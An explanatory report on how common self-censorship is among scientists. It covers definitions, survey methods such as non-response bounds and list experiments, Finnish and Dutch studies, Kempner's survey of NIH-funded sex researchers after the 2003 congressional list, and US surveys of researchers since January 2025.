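# Anticipatory self-censorship among scientists and how common it is

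## What counts as self-censorship and how it is measured

Scientists self-censor when they withhold or soften a question, finding or criticism that they think is sound in order to avoid a penalty, such as a lost grant, a lost job or a damaged reputation. Sociologists and philosophers have written about the practice for decades, and public bodies now want to know how common it is. Members of the Dutch parliament called for an inquiry in 2021, and the Council of Europe included the subject in a series of policy briefs launched in 2025. The question arises wherever researchers depend on someone else's money or goodwill, including in sex research, nutrition and companies that build artificial intelligence.

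Self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves little evidence. *New paper explores censorship and self-censorship in science* (2023) points out that measuring it means capturing studies that nobody published and statements that nobody made. Most of the evidence therefore comes from asking researchers what they have held back, and their answers depend heavily on the definition, the wording and who replies.

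### The main terms

*Anticipatory self-censorship* occurs when researchers censor themselves before any order or threat, because of how they predict a funder, an employer or their peers would react. Suppose that Ines, a chemist at a public institute, measures the air in schools and begins to suspect that the purifiers a ministry has bought for them do very little. The ministry pays for most of her work. Nobody there has mentioned purifiers to her, but she leaves the question out of her next proposal because she expects officials to hold it against her.

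A year later Ines tests the purifiers anyway, with money left over from another project, and writes a report. The ministry's press office holds it for eight months and removes the main result. This is *suppression*, an act by someone else that blocks, delays or alters research or its communication. Ines has not censored herself. If an official then warns her that the next contract depends on a friendlier tone, and she softens her next report, that is self-censorship, but it is not anticipatory because a threat came first.

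Then the story reaches the newspapers, and a member of parliament calls Ines's work a waste of public money. Ines stops giving interviews. Tomas, who studies ventilation at another university and whom nobody has criticised, shelves a study of his own. A *chilling effect* is the spread of self-censorship after a visible attack or penalty, including among people who were not targeted. One of Ines's colleagues worries about the ministry all year but still publishes everything, so he has not censored himself.

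### Where the pressure comes from

Pressure can also come from sources other than a ministry. *Freedom of Expression Challenged* (Väliverronen and Saikkonen, 2021) sorts Finnish researchers' experiences into four forms of control, according to who exerts it. It draws on two online questionnaires, from 2015 and 2017, by the Committee for Public Information, a body under the Finnish education ministry. Each had twelve open-ended questions, and the answers filled about fifty pages. The study also used ten long interviews with environmental researchers.

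*Political and economic control* comes from governments, companies and other funders. One respondent who did commissioned research said that a client's representative wanted a "comfort sample" instead of a random one and, when he failed to influence the sample, interfered with the whole study. Another said that officials kept results out of a final report because the results would have shown that government policy was increasing inequality. Both accounts describe suppression, whereas other respondents described self-censorship: they felt that they had to hold back critical comments to protect their positions or future funding.

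*Organisational control* comes from the employer. Väliverronen and Saikkonen found it mainly in state research institutes, where staff may need permission for an interview or an opinion piece. One interviewee had agreed a press release with the project's steering group, but the institute's management rejected it as too negative and harmful to the institute's business. The best-documented Finnish case concerns VTT, a state technical research centre. In 2010 its researchers accused the management of silencing them. One had received a written warning after giving evidence to a parliamentary committee on nuclear power, and another could not send a newspaper an opinion piece about burning peat. The Parliamentary Ombudsman investigated and concluded that VTT had violated its researchers' freedom of expression.

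Väliverronen and Saikkonen call control by rival academics *horizontal control*. Respondents described emeritus professors who mocked younger researchers on Facebook, and opponents who took scientific disputes to the media because their arguments would have failed among specialists. The two researchers admit that such control is hard to distinguish from ordinary criticism. *Control from the public* covers hate mail, organised trolling and baseless complaints of misconduct. One respondent said it was becoming impossible to interest young researchers in some sensitive topics because they knew how the public would react.

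Väliverronen and Saikkonen's work is useful for identifying where pressure on researchers comes from, but it does not measure how often researchers give in. The 2015 questionnaire drew 525 responses, 350 of them complete, and the 2017 one drew 255 complete responses, all from people who chose to answer an open invitation. Social scientists and humanities scholars made up 61% of the second group. Väliverronen and Saikkonen concentrated on respondents who had met with aggression or suppression, and mostly took their accounts at face value. The only prevalence figures are for hostile feedback after public appearances: around 40% had never received any, another 40% had received it rarely, about 20% occasionally and 2% to 3% often. These figures do not show how many people then fell silent. By 2017 a new government had cut research budgets and its prime minister had sneered at "sundry academics",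 and Väliverronen and Saikkonen think the government's unpopularity among academics partly explains the concern they recorded.

### The disputed boundary

Every grant applicant shapes the proposal to suit the funder. If that counts as self-censorship, nearly all scientists practise it and the term is no longer useful. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, accepted that researchers edit their plans this way all the time, so she reserved the term for silences that her respondents attributed to one political controversy. Her definition excludes routine fundraising, but it would also exclude anticipatory self-censorship such as that in Ines's first proposal, which no controversy preceded.

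Peer review raises the same difficulty. An author who drops a claim at a reviewer's request may be giving in or learning something, and Jackson (2026), in *Fifty Shades of Academic Self-Censorship*, doubts that academics could ever agree on which it is in each case. A scientist may also keep quiet out of modesty, because the evidence for an opinion is too thin, according to *Self-censorship*, Erasmus Magazine's news account of the Dutch inquiry.

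A workable test is whether the researcher would have acted differently without the expected penalty. Festenstein (2018) offers philosophical support for this test in *Self-Censorship for Democrats*. On his account, someone self-censors when she withholds something we could otherwise have expected her to express, she has some real control over the choice, and a relationship of power explains it. He distinguishes this from tact and from a negotiator's caginess.

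If Ines declines to comment on asthma treatment because she is not a physician, she is not self-censoring, since she would decline even if she faced no penalty for speaking. The same is true if she rewords a sentence to spare a colleague's feelings. Grant applications are a little harder to classify, because an applicant always loses something when a proposal is rejected. If a foundation funds only work on lead pipes, it will reject a study of air purifiers whatever the study might find, so an applicant who proposes a study of pipes instead is just following the rules. But if the programme covers indoor air, and she leaves out purifiers because she expects an unwelcome finding to lose her this grant or the next, she is self-censoring, because the penalty depends on what she might find. The distinction is less clear when a funder sets its priorities to keep awkward questions out, and the Finnish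 respondents' complaints about companies and ministries suggest that this is a realistic concern.

The test has two weak points. The first is that people can absorb a prohibition until they no longer notice it. In the Council of Europe brief *Self-censorship in academia*, Kováts and Rónay warn that self-censorship can become unconscious, and that from outside it often looks the same as conformity, obedience or having no opinion. A researcher who has come to share her funder's distaste for a topic would avoid it even if there were no penalty, so the test would not count her as self-censoring, although pressure may have formed her view.

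Definitions also differ on how severe the penalty may be. Elford (2026), in *What's Wrong With Self-Censorship?*, counts a silence as self-censorship only if it is voluntary, meaning that the person had a reasonable alternative. By this definition, somebody who stays silent because she reasonably believes that speaking would destroy her career is not censoring herself. That may be right for a philosopher who wants to assign responsibility, but it would be awkward for measurement because it excludes the gravest cases. Elford also leaves open where the line should fall between a mild rebuke and a ruined career. The survey researchers whose definitions appear below set no limit on how severe the penalty can be.

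Their definitions differ in other ways. For the Dutch inquiry, van der Graaf, Evers and colleagues (2023), in *Onderzoek naar zelfcensuur in hoger onderwijs en wetenschap*, a study by the consultancy Technopolis for the education ministry, began by putting three existing definitions to an advisory group. Their volume of appendices, *Onderzoek naar academische zelfcensuur in hoger onderwijs en wetenschap* (2023), sets out the choice:

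- The Dutch academy of sciences includes unconscious avoidance of questions or results that society or politicians find undesirable.
- The Clingendael institute, a think tank on international relations, includes limits that authors set themselves to spare an audience's feelings, as well as those meant to avoid trouble with a government.
- The psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal requires that the withholding be intentional and voluntary, with no formal obstacle, but does not mention a penalty.

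The Dutch team found that none of the three fully suited its purpose. It defined self-censorship as adjusting behaviour and expression in teaching and research in response to external pressure, whether expected or experienced. It excluded students who don't raise a hand for fear of giving a stupid answer, and speakers who rephrase an argument to sound more respectful. The definition was deliberately broad, which suits a first exploration, but Ines's omission before anyone had spoken to her and her retreat after a threat would be counted in the same percentage.

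### Four things a survey can count

When a headline gives a percentage of scientists who "face self-censorship", the figure may refer to any of four things:

- acts of suppression by others;
- acts of self-censorship by the respondent;
- fears, including a general sense of being under restriction;
- beliefs about what colleagues do, or about the state of the field.

The four can diverge widely within one group. Van der Graaf and colleagues put questions of the last three kinds to the same sample of Dutch researchers, and obtained these results:

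| What the researchers reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Feeling fairly to very strongly restricted in communicating with the public | 29% |
| Censoring themselves in communicating with the public, several times in three years | 19% |
| Censoring themselves in conversation with immediate colleagues, several times in three years | 25% |
| Seeing self-censorship as a fair to very strong threat to the diversity of perspectives | 47% |

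A journalist could accurately report either 19% or 47% from this survey. The share of respondents who had censored themselves several times ranged from 4% to 26%, depending on the research activity. The threshold also affects the results, because the Dutch team grouped people who had censored themselves once in three years with those who never had. That is reasonable for remarks over coffee, but it may hide a lot of self-censorship about research topics, since a scientist who abandoned a single important project would be grouped with those who had never censored themselves.

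Rates of self-censorship also differ by discipline. Erasmus Magazine reports that 24% of researchers in health care had censored themselves in press releases, interviews and similar public communication, compared with 2% of natural scientists and 1% of those in agriculture and nature. Such breakdowns can rest on very few people, as only 24 members of law faculties completed the questionnaire.

Asking scientists about their colleagues produces the most inflated figures, because many people can report the same case. If one person in a department of forty drops a study out of fear and tells everybody, only that person, or 2.5% of the department, can truthfully report having done so, but the other thirty-nine can truthfully report knowing a colleague who has. Several of the Finnish remarks about silence are second-hand in this way, describing what "many colleagues" do.

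### Who answers, and what they leave out

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. When it is low, the result depends on a guess about everyone else, and *non-response bounds* show how large that guess is. Let r be the response rate and p the share of respondents who report the experience. If none of the silent invitees had it, the prevalence among everyone invited is

lowest = r × p

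and if all of them had it, the prevalence is

highest = r × p + (1 − r).

Suppose a team invites 1,000 scientists to take a survey, 400 answer, and 100 of those say they have held back a finding. That is 25% of respondents, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 10% (only those 100) to 70% (those 100 plus the 600 who never replied). The gap between these bounds always equals the share who did not answer, here 60 percentage points, however many people the team invites.

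The Dutch survey's random sample is a strength, but only 10% of those sampled responded. Among respondents, 19% had censored themselves in public communication. The share for the whole sample could therefore range from about 2%, if no nonrespondents had censored themselves, to about 92%, if all of them had, though neither extreme is plausible. Van der Graaf and colleagues weighted the answers so that respondents resembled the profession in background characteristics. This corrects for an excess of professors, for example, but not for an excess of frightened or confident people, because nobody knows how many of either the profession contains.

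A *self-selected sample* consists of people who responded to an open invitation. Even the bounds cannot be calculated for such a sample, because there is no list of invitees and so no response rate. The Finnish questionnaires have this defect, as do the surveys that the Utrecht Young Academy advertised on noticeboards and in newsletters at Utrecht University, which received 287 answers in 2023 and 129 in 2025. A shift in opinion between those years could be a shift in who replied. The Dutch inquiry also ran an open consultation, advertised on LinkedIn, that drew 75 responses. It used the consultation to collect experiences and the random sample to estimate prevalence.

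The direction of the error from self-selection is unknown unless a study has some independent information about the people who didn't take part. Self-selection probably often inflates the result, because people with a grievance are keen to talk about it. But the most frightened researchers have good reason to ignore a questionnaire about their fears, especially if they doubt its anonymity. Kempner encountered both eager and fearful researchers among the people she invited.

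Those who do answer may still answer inaccurately. Most questions cover several years, and people's memories of their motives change. A scientist whose project failed for mundane reasons may come to blame politics, while another who dropped a topic out of fear may now believe it never interested her much. Admitting to self-censorship is also uncomfortable, since it means admitting to a lack of candour. Kováts and Rónay mention both people's reluctance to admit that they stayed silent and their tendency to rationalise their silence afterwards.

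### The list experiment

Survey researchers can use a *list experiment*, also known as the item count technique, to ask questions that people hesitate to answer honestly. They divide respondents at random into two groups. The control group might see four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper last month" or "I have worked abroad". The treatment group sees the same four and a sensitive fifth, such as "I have left out a sound finding for fear of losing funding." Respondents in both groups report only how many of the statements are true for them, so nobody can tell from an answer of 2 which statements apply.

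If the control group averages 1.8 and the treatment group 2.1, the extra 0.3 must come from the fifth statement, because respondents were assigned at random and the four harmless statements should contribute about 1.8 in both groups. Each person to whom the fifth statement applies adds one to the treatment group's total, so it applies to an estimated 30% of respondents.

The calculation holds only if people count truthfully and the extra statement does not change how they answer the other four. Anyone to whom all five statements apply is also unprotected, since an answer of 5 reveals that the sensitive one applies. The method is also less precise than a direct question. With 250 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval around that 30% would run from about 12% to 48%, whereas asking the same 500 people directly would give a margin of about four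 points either way. The list experiment is therefore worth using only if people would conceal a great deal when asked directly.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, compared thirty years of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias from sensitive questions is typically small. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary surveys of scientists, but the average comes from other topics and does not show how candid researchers are about their own self-censorship. Blair and colleagues note that people may hide an answer because they could lose money by telling the truth, as well as from embarrassment, and a scientist who fears for a grant has that financial motive.

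No published list experiment on scientists' own self-censorship seems to exist. In the nearest case, *Handle with Care*, Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020) used the technique in a large survey of academics to estimate two forms of misconduct, self-plagiarism and data manipulation. The results gave them little confidence in this technique or in a second indirect method, and they advised colleagues to avoid both or at least use them with care. Respondents who don't see how reporting only a count protects them have no reason to be franker than if they were asked directly. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) instead infer self-censorship from changes in the content of economists' papers after the US government flagged certain words in early 2025.

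## Sex and drug-use researchers after the 2003 list sent to Congress

In 2003 politicians and religious campaigners in the United States attacked more than 250 federal grants, most for research on sex, drug use and HIV. None of the grants lost its funding. Yet when the sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed the scientists three years later, about half said they had changed how they described their work, and about one in six had given up a study. Kempner had the names of everyone involved, so her survey has a response rate, unlike the Finnish and Utrecht ones.

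### The amendment, the hearing and the list

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the US government's main funder of medical research. On 10 July 2003, while the House of Representatives debated the agency's budget, the Pennsylvania Republican Patrick Toomey proposed an amendment to cut off five grants that NIH had already awarded. Four were for studies of ageing men's sexual behaviour; drug use and HIV risk among Asian sex workers in San Francisco; the health of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender American Indians and Alaska Natives; and the effect of emotional states on sexual risk-taking. The fifth was for a study of the human population and the environment in a Chinese nature reserve, according to COSSA's *Washington Update* (2003), the newsletter of a lobbying group for the social sciences. Agres (2003), in *Politicizing research or responsible oversight?*, put the cost of the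 four sex studies at about $1.5 million for the coming year, out of an NIH budget of $27.66 billion.

Toomey argued that NIH should keep its budget but spend the money on diseases such as childhood cancer, that private donors could pay for sex research, and that Congress had a duty to step in when peer review went wrong (Congressional Record, 2003). Ralph Regula, the Republican in charge of the bill, replied that the critics had picked the grants out of a database with a single paragraph on each of 40,000 projects. He warned that managing grants one by one would "put a chill on medical research". The amendment failed by 210 to 212. One California Republican spoke against it on principle and then voted for it, which suggests how awkward these grants were to defend in public.

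On 2 October NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, appeared before a joint hearing of a House and a Senate committee. One congressman asked him why NIH was paying people to drink alcohol and watch pornography. According to the October issue of COSSA's *Washington Update* (2003), the congressman had conflated two parts of an application, and the grant did not involve alcohol. Another congressman, Michael Ferguson, asked for a written account of the medical benefits of such research. His request covered Toomey's five grants and five others, and eight of the ten dealt with sexual behaviour.

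Zerhouni's staff then asked the House committee for Ferguson's list, but a committee employee mistakenly sent a much longer one drawn up by the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group. It listed more than 250 grants held by 157 principal investigators (the scientists who lead a grant). Some of the grants had already ended, as the Association for Psychological Science's *NIH Research Under Scrutiny* pointed out. Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore the list.

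NIH staff responded to the list by contacting the researchers the agency funded. They asked for "thumbnail descriptions" of the projects' public benefits and warned that Congress might investigate, The Advocate (2003) reported. The agency wanted to be ready to defend the grants. A spokesman for the House committee said that it had not asked NIH to do anything, according to California Healthline's *NIH Notifies Researchers That Congress Questions Some HIV/AIDS, Sexuality Studies*.

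Zerhouni also ordered a review of the studies. His staff had to judge whether each one was relevant to public health, used sound and ethical methods, had gone through proper peer review, and received funding in proportion to the burden of sexually related disease. California Healthline's *NIH Director Elias Zerhouni Defends Sexual Health-Related Studies in Letter to Lawmakers* reported that the review covered about 190 studies. In January 2004, Zerhouni told Congress in a letter that the research was "distasteful to some" but important, and he defended all of it. At least one critic, the Republican congressman Mark Souder, called the letter "an unbelievable rationalization".

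The investigators thus feared only a future penalty. Their self-censorship followed an open attack, so it was a chilling effect rather than the purest kind of anticipatory self-censorship. But no official policy required them to change anything, and their funder had publicly sided with them.

### What the investigators reported

Kempner first interviewed investigators by telephone between October 2005 and June 2006. She sorted them by seniority, type of employer and whether a politician had named their grant in Congress, then sampled at random within those groups until she had 30 participants. Eight of the ten whose grants had come up in Congress agreed to talk. The interviews averaged 64 minutes and began with open questions about how the controversy had changed the person's research.

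She used the answers to write an online questionnaire, which she sent to all 162 investigators between June and October 2006. (Some of the ten named in Congress were also among the 157 on the list.) Eighty-two completed it (51%). The table shows their responses, with head counts calculated from Kempner's percentages, and the non-response bounds for all 162 investigators.

| What investigators did because of the controversy | Respondents | Share of the 82 | Possible share of all 162 |
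|---|---|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts | 42 | 51% | 26% to 75% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 6 | 7% | 4% to 53% |
| Dropped a study or did not renew it | 14 | 17% | 9% to 58% |
| Changed job, country or career | 4 | 5% | 2% to 52% |

For word removal, the bounds are 42 and 122 out of 162 (26% to 75%), which is wide but much narrower than the Dutch survey's 2% to 92%. The lower bounds are the most useful because they require no assumptions about the people who did not answer. At least a quarter of the scientists under attack said they had changed their wording, and at least one in twelve said they had dropped a study.

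Kempner writes in her abstract that a quarter of the sample eliminated entire topics, but in her results this 24% includes the 7% who had reframed a study and were still working on some version of it.

### Disguising a study and abandoning it

The words that investigators removed included "gay", "homophobia", "AIDS", "sex workers", "needle-exchange" and "harm-reduction". One respondent now used "women at risk" instead of "sex workers". Most of these investigators assumed that the Traditional Values Coalition had found its targets by searching NIH's public grant database for keywords, and Regula's account of how Toomey's grants came to light makes that plausible. Changing a project's title and abstract would hide it from another such search without changing the research.

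Most investigators regarded these changes as cosmetic. They are still a mild form of self-censorship, mild because the scientist still asks the question and can publish the answer in plain words. The harm falls mainly on other people. Some investigators complained that vague wording made it harder to find the most advanced work in the database, and it also gave the public a less accurate picture of the research it was funding.

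The disguises also hid how much damage the controversy did. In 2008 NIH's acting director, Raynard Kington, told *Scientific American* ("Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?") that the agency's support for research on AIDS, sex and drugs had not changed. A keyword search of the grant database could not confirm or refute his claim, because a missing word might mean that there was no such study or only that it was described in other words. The same ambiguity affects any attempt to infer self-censorship from texts, including the 2025 work on economists by Rohner and colleagues.

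Abandoning a study is more serious, because nobody may ever learn what it would have found. NIH's reviewers had already commented on one team's proposal to study men who have sex with men, and the team only had to revise and resubmit it. Instead, one member said, the team "kind of sat on that" because the government did not seem to want to fund research on that population. Other investigators avoided adolescents' sexual health, abortion, emergency contraception, condom use and childhood sexual abuse. Kempner's 17% includes studies that the researchers' administrators had judged politically hopeless, so not all of it is self-censorship.

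Reframing falls in between. A sexuality researcher gave up studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health among monogamous, married heterosexual couples. This left the original question unanswered, as stopping work would have. Another investigator added abstinence to a project despite believing that research had already shown it doesn't work. That investigator withheld a professional judgement and presumably spent some of the grant on something he or she thought useless.

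The four career changes are harder to rank. Two investigators left jobs where they had to fund their own salaries from grants and took research jobs with guaranteed pay. A third moved abroad "for a more supportive science environment" and continued the research. Only the fourth left academic research. These were large personal sacrifices, but a scientist with a guaranteed salary or a friendlier government may be freer to speak than before, so changing jobs or countries is not in itself self-censorship.

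Few of the others could do without NIH funding. A quarter of respondents said the controversy had made them more likely to look for money elsewhere, yet all but eight of the 82 had already sent NIH another proposal. In interviews, they explained that only federal grants could pay for projects as large as the ones they had in mind. They would rather submit something politically safe to NIH than do the work they wanted on a smaller budget.

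### The advice from NIH's own staff

The investigators acted on advice from NIH staff as well as their own predictions. Several told Kempner that NIH project officers, who deal with applicants, often recommended removing sensitive words. Sometimes the advice went further, and one interviewee admitted that following it could amount to "doing a different project".

The practice predated the list. In April 2003, three months before Toomey's amendment, The New York Times' *Certain Words Can Trip Up AIDS Grants, Scientists Say* (2003) reported that federal health officials had warned AIDS researchers to expect unusual scrutiny. An anonymous NIH official told the newspaper that project officers were passing on the advice about wording at meetings and by telephone. The official added, in a part of the article reposted by TGCrossroads, "You won't find any paper or anything that advises people to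 do this." The health department denied that it screened applications for political content. The Advocate's *NIH, CDC warn AIDS researchers to avoid "controversial" wording in grant applications* (2003) reported that an NIH spokesman would neither confirm nor deny that project officers were giving such warnings.

NIH's leaders denied giving such advice. At the October hearing, a congressman asked Zerhouni whether the agency was advising applicants to avoid certain buzzwords, and he said no. Five years later, Kington told Scientific American, "We have not encouraged them to change their wording." The denials and the researchers' accounts could both be true if individual project officers gave the advice on their own initiative and never wrote it down. The anonymous official and Kempner's interviewees independently described something like this, years apart, which makes their accounts more likely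 to be right.

This kind of advice makes it hard to tell self-censorship from obedience. A project officer who suggests "women at risk" is not giving an order and probably means to help. But the officer works for the agency that will decide on the grant, so the applicant may reasonably conclude that the old wording is dangerous. Kempner told Scientific American that NIH officers were also encouraging researchers to apply for money to study controversial topics, and that some researchers either missed the message or did not believe it. The instructions on what to leave out probably made the encouragement less convincing.

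### Fear for the field, confidence about oneself

Of Kempner's respondents, 55% agreed that the political environment had made NIH less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, and 71% agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect. When describing themselves, 54% said they were nervous, fearful or "paranoid". But only 34% thought the controversy had made them less likely to get NIH funding themselves.

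Kempner attributes the investigators' confidence to self-censorship. They believed that NIH would still pay for sex research if they presented it carefully, and they had learned to do so. If so, the 34% measures how much danger they saw after taking precautions, and a low figure does not mean that the threat had passed. This explanation is persuasive and fits what people said in the interviews, but it would be stronger if Kempner had shown that the confident respondents were the ones who had changed their wording.

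The wording of the questions may also explain part of the puzzle. Respondents considered the effect of the "current political environment" on the field, but the effect of "this controversy" on themselves. A respondent could believe that the Bush administration had made NIH timid about sex research in general, but that appearing on the list had made no further difference to her own chances of funding. Respondents had also already won at least one NIH grant, so they had reason to expect to do better than the average applicant.

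Ten per cent of the researchers studied felt pride on learning that they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. In *How Do Scientists React to Controversy?*, her slides for a talk on the study, Kempner quotes one who emailed friends to boast of being on a blacklist. Several said that the attack had made them more determined to finish the work and publicise it. But Kempner found that the defiant researchers censored themselves too. A scientist who is determined to complete a study of sex workers has good reason to keep those words out of the title. Defiance may well have kept researchers from abandoning their studies while encouraging them to disguise the work. Tenure, seniority, gender and discipline did not distinguish the emboldened researchers from the rest, and the sample was too small to show what did.

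### How much the survey can prove

Kempner says that her study cannot establish that the controversy caused the self-censorship. She had no comparison group. To measure the list's effect, a study would also need to survey sex researchers who were not on it, and perhaps scientists in an uncontroversial field such as heart disease, some of whom must also have reworded applications and dropped projects between 2003 and 2006. There is also no clean baseline, since project officers were already advising people on wording in April 2003. Some of the 42 who removed words might have done so without Toomey or the Coalition.

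Respondents looking back from 2006 had more cause for alarm than the events of 2003 alone had given them, because the House had since voted against more research grants. Toomey had lost his vote, but in September 2004 the House approved an amendment by Randy Neugebauer, a Texas Republican, to cut two more grants from NIH's mental health institute, as COSSA's *House Approves Symbolic Attacks on NIH Grants* reported. The Senate later removed the cut. In June 2005, a few months before Kempner's interviews began, Neugebauer won a voice vote against the grants of two more psychologists, according to the University at Buffalo.

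Money was also getting tighter. Regula told the House in 2003 that NIH funded about 30% of applications, and by 2008 Kington put the figure at about one in five. These rough figures suggest that many proposals failed for ordinary reasons. One investigator in Kempner's slides decided against a third resubmission, feeling "unfairly judged" because of the controversy. That may have been true, or the reviewers may simply have disliked the proposal. After two or three years, the investigator could hardly know which. Some participants checked their memories against their own files, which helps with dates and correspondence but less with motives. Kempner's questions also named the controversy and asked what it had changed, which could have encouraged participants to blame it.

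Three people explicitly refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, and eight were openly enthusiastic about the study. Kempner thinks the survey probably missed some of the most frightened and most self-censoring researchers, and attracted some who were keen to speak out. People who had left research may also have been hard to trace.

The share of researchers who censored themselves depends on what counts as self-censorship. Kempner writes that a majority did, which is correct if changing a title counts. In her slides, the figure for "lowering profile/disguising research" is 46%. If only dropped and reframed studies count, the figure is 24%, which comes closest to measuring research that went undone.

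These percentages do not apply to scientists in general, or even to all sex researchers. Kempner surveyed people whom politicians or campaigners had singled out, when they had most to fear, and all of them were established enough to lead an NIH grant. She did not survey doctoral students choosing a topic, junior researchers without a first grant, or colleagues in HIV prevention who were not on the list. These people had less reason to expect an attack, but they also had less to lose by choosing another subject before putting years into this one. A student who did so would have had no proposal to withdraw or title to change.

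## US researchers since January 2025

Since January 2025, US agencies have cancelled thousands of research grants and told some researchers which words to delete from their project descriptions. The politicians who attacked sex research in 2003, by contrast, did not get any grants cancelled. Scientists report a great deal of self-censorship since January 2025, but they also report obeying orders, and some published percentages count both together.

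### The federal actions and the official reasons

On 20 and 21 January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes and "gender ideology". Later that month, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On* (2026), the National Science Foundation (NSF) cancelled the expert panels that review its grants. NSF supplies about a quarter of federal money for basic research at universities. In February journalists reported that NSF and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) were screening documents for flagged words such as "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". Rohner and colleagues point out that the published list was unofficial and that using a listed word did not automatically mean losing a grant. NSF staff reportedly worked from a list similar to one that the Republican minority on a Senate committee had published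 in October 2024, before the election.

On 4 March 2025, NIH gave its staff written guidance on projects that did not support DEI activities but whose descriptions contained related language, according to *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Officials were to request a new version with "the DEI language removed" before releasing the next year's money. A federal court struck down the directives on 16 June. On 21 August the Supreme Court left them void but suspended the part of the ruling that had reversed grant terminations. In December NIH introduced software that reportedly checks applications against at least 235 terms.

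NIH and NSF cancelled or suspended 7,840 grants in 2025, according to *Nature* figures cited in *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026). Some of the grants have since resumed. In spring 2025, the government also froze funding at whole universities, including Columbia and Harvard, and moved to deport foreign students who had protested against Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza.

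The administration says that it is correcting abuses. The titles of its orders refer to "wasteful" DEI programmes, "illegal discrimination" and "merit-based opportunity". Its main stated reason for the demands on universities was that they had fostered antisemitism and failed to protect Jewish students, according to Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump’s second first 100 days* (2025). It also presents its measures as a defence of academic freedom. When Undark asked the health department about a withdrawn paper on rural health that contained a table of demographic data, a spokesperson replied that all documents the department publishes must comply with the executive orders (*The Chilling Effect of DEI Crackdowns in Scientific Publishing*, 2025).

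### Topics that researchers say they have avoided

The highest figures come from SciOPS, an Arizona State University survey panel of academic scientists. Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson reported the results in The Conversation in May 2026, in *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*. They drew a random sample of panel members and received 280 responses from 131 universities, in fields such as biology, chemistry, engineering and public health. They asked whether respondents had censored themselves in specific ways since January 2025 out of concern about negative consequences for their work or career. Of the respondents, 55% had edited keywords in research proposals, almost half had reframed research topics, about 43% had cautioned students or collaborators about what they said in public, and more than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic.

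These questions fit the definition of self-censorship well because they cover acts and specify the motive. If the last figure is right, scientists whom nobody had singled out gave up topics about twice as often as Kempner's investigators, 17% of whom had dropped a study. However, with 280 respondents, the sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. SciOPS calls the survey nationally representative, but members had already agreed to join a panel, Welch and Johnson's article gives no response rate, and scientists with strong feelings about federal policy may have been more likely to reply. The first item also covered people who had "reviewed or adjusted" keywords, which would include someone who checked a proposal and changed nothing.

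Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors the state of American democracy, surveyed 760 political scientists between 21 and 28 April 2025. It asked whether they currently refrained from expressing themselves in four areas because of the situation on campus or the broader political environment. A fifth (20%) were avoiding research topics, fewer than were avoiding topics in class (33%) or in conversation with students outside class (40%), or holding back in public, for example on social media (55%). Altogether, 61% held back in at least one area. This total is a poor measure of self-censorship in research because it includes people who held back only in other areas.

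The word "currently" also doesn't specify when the self-censorship began. Marc Lynch and Shibley Telhami surveyed 614 Middle East specialists in the first weeks of the new administration, and they write in *Academic Self-Censorship Under Trump* that conditions had already been bad for most of them under President Biden. Bright Line Watch tried to isolate the effect of 2025 by asking respondents to rate their academic freedom as it was and as it would have been without the events since 20 January. For research, 76% gave the same rating both times, 22% thought they would have had more freedom without those events, and 2% thought they would have had less. People are not very good at imagining how they would have felt in different circumstances, but the answers suggest that most political scientists saw no change in their own freedom to do research by April.

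In the largest survey, Ruediger and colleagues at the non-profit research group Ithaka S+R sent a questionnaire to 225,663 academic email addresses in the autumn of 2025 and analysed 4,003 responses. Twenty per cent of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years "due to changes in state law or policy". The brief's first key finding is that "state and federal policies" are shaping research agendas, but none of the items on federal policy covered avoiding a topic, so the 20% does not measure how researchers responded to the Trump administration. The response rate was also only 2.98%, so without assumptions about non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 0.6% to 98%.

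### Fear and worry

Two other surveys measure how threatened scientists feel. In June and July 2025, a group of scientific societies sent 35,166 emails to their members in ecology, evolution and marine science. They received 1,742 responses and used 1,392 of them, about 4% of the number of emails. In the American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2025), 48% of respondents said that a "chilling effect on free speech" had affected them. A scientist could choose that answer because she had dropped a paper, her colleagues had gone quiet or the mood in her department was tense.

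The Wildlife Society, one of the participating bodies, described the result to its members in stronger terms, saying that nearly half of respondents mentioned "being silenced" and felt pressure to censor their language in reports, grant proposals and public communications. Some respondents did describe such pressure in written comments, but the 48% had only ticked a box about a chilling effect. The Wildlife Society also warned that the people worst affected may have been the most likely to respond, while government employees and immigrants may not have responded for fear of retaliation. It also quoted the 2% who welcomed the new policies, one of whom was glad that "useless research" could no longer rely on government money.

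For *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, Shalev, Nowels and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,904 early-career scientists between April and June 2025, with a much better response rate of 34%. All held NIH awards that support researchers on the way to their first independent grant. Funding had been disrupted for 42%, another 55% were concerned that theirs might be, and 2% reported neither disruption nor concern. When explaining how likely they were to stay in research, 63% cited government restrictions on research topics. These scientists had good reason to choose safe subjects, but the survey measured their worries and career plans, not whether they had censored themselves.

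### Who holds back, and what they fear

Scientists without US citizenship seem to be the most cautious. In the Bright Line Watch survey, 78% of them refrained from speaking in public, compared with 55% of all respondents. Three-quarters of the non-citizens who censored themselves cited their immigration or residency status, as did 45% of the self-censoring naturalised citizens and 2% of those born in the United States. Non-citizens made up only 2% of the sample, or about 15 people, so the exact percentages for them are unreliable. But the gap is large and easy to explain, since visa holders who offend the government might have to leave the country rather than just lose a grant, as a citizen might.

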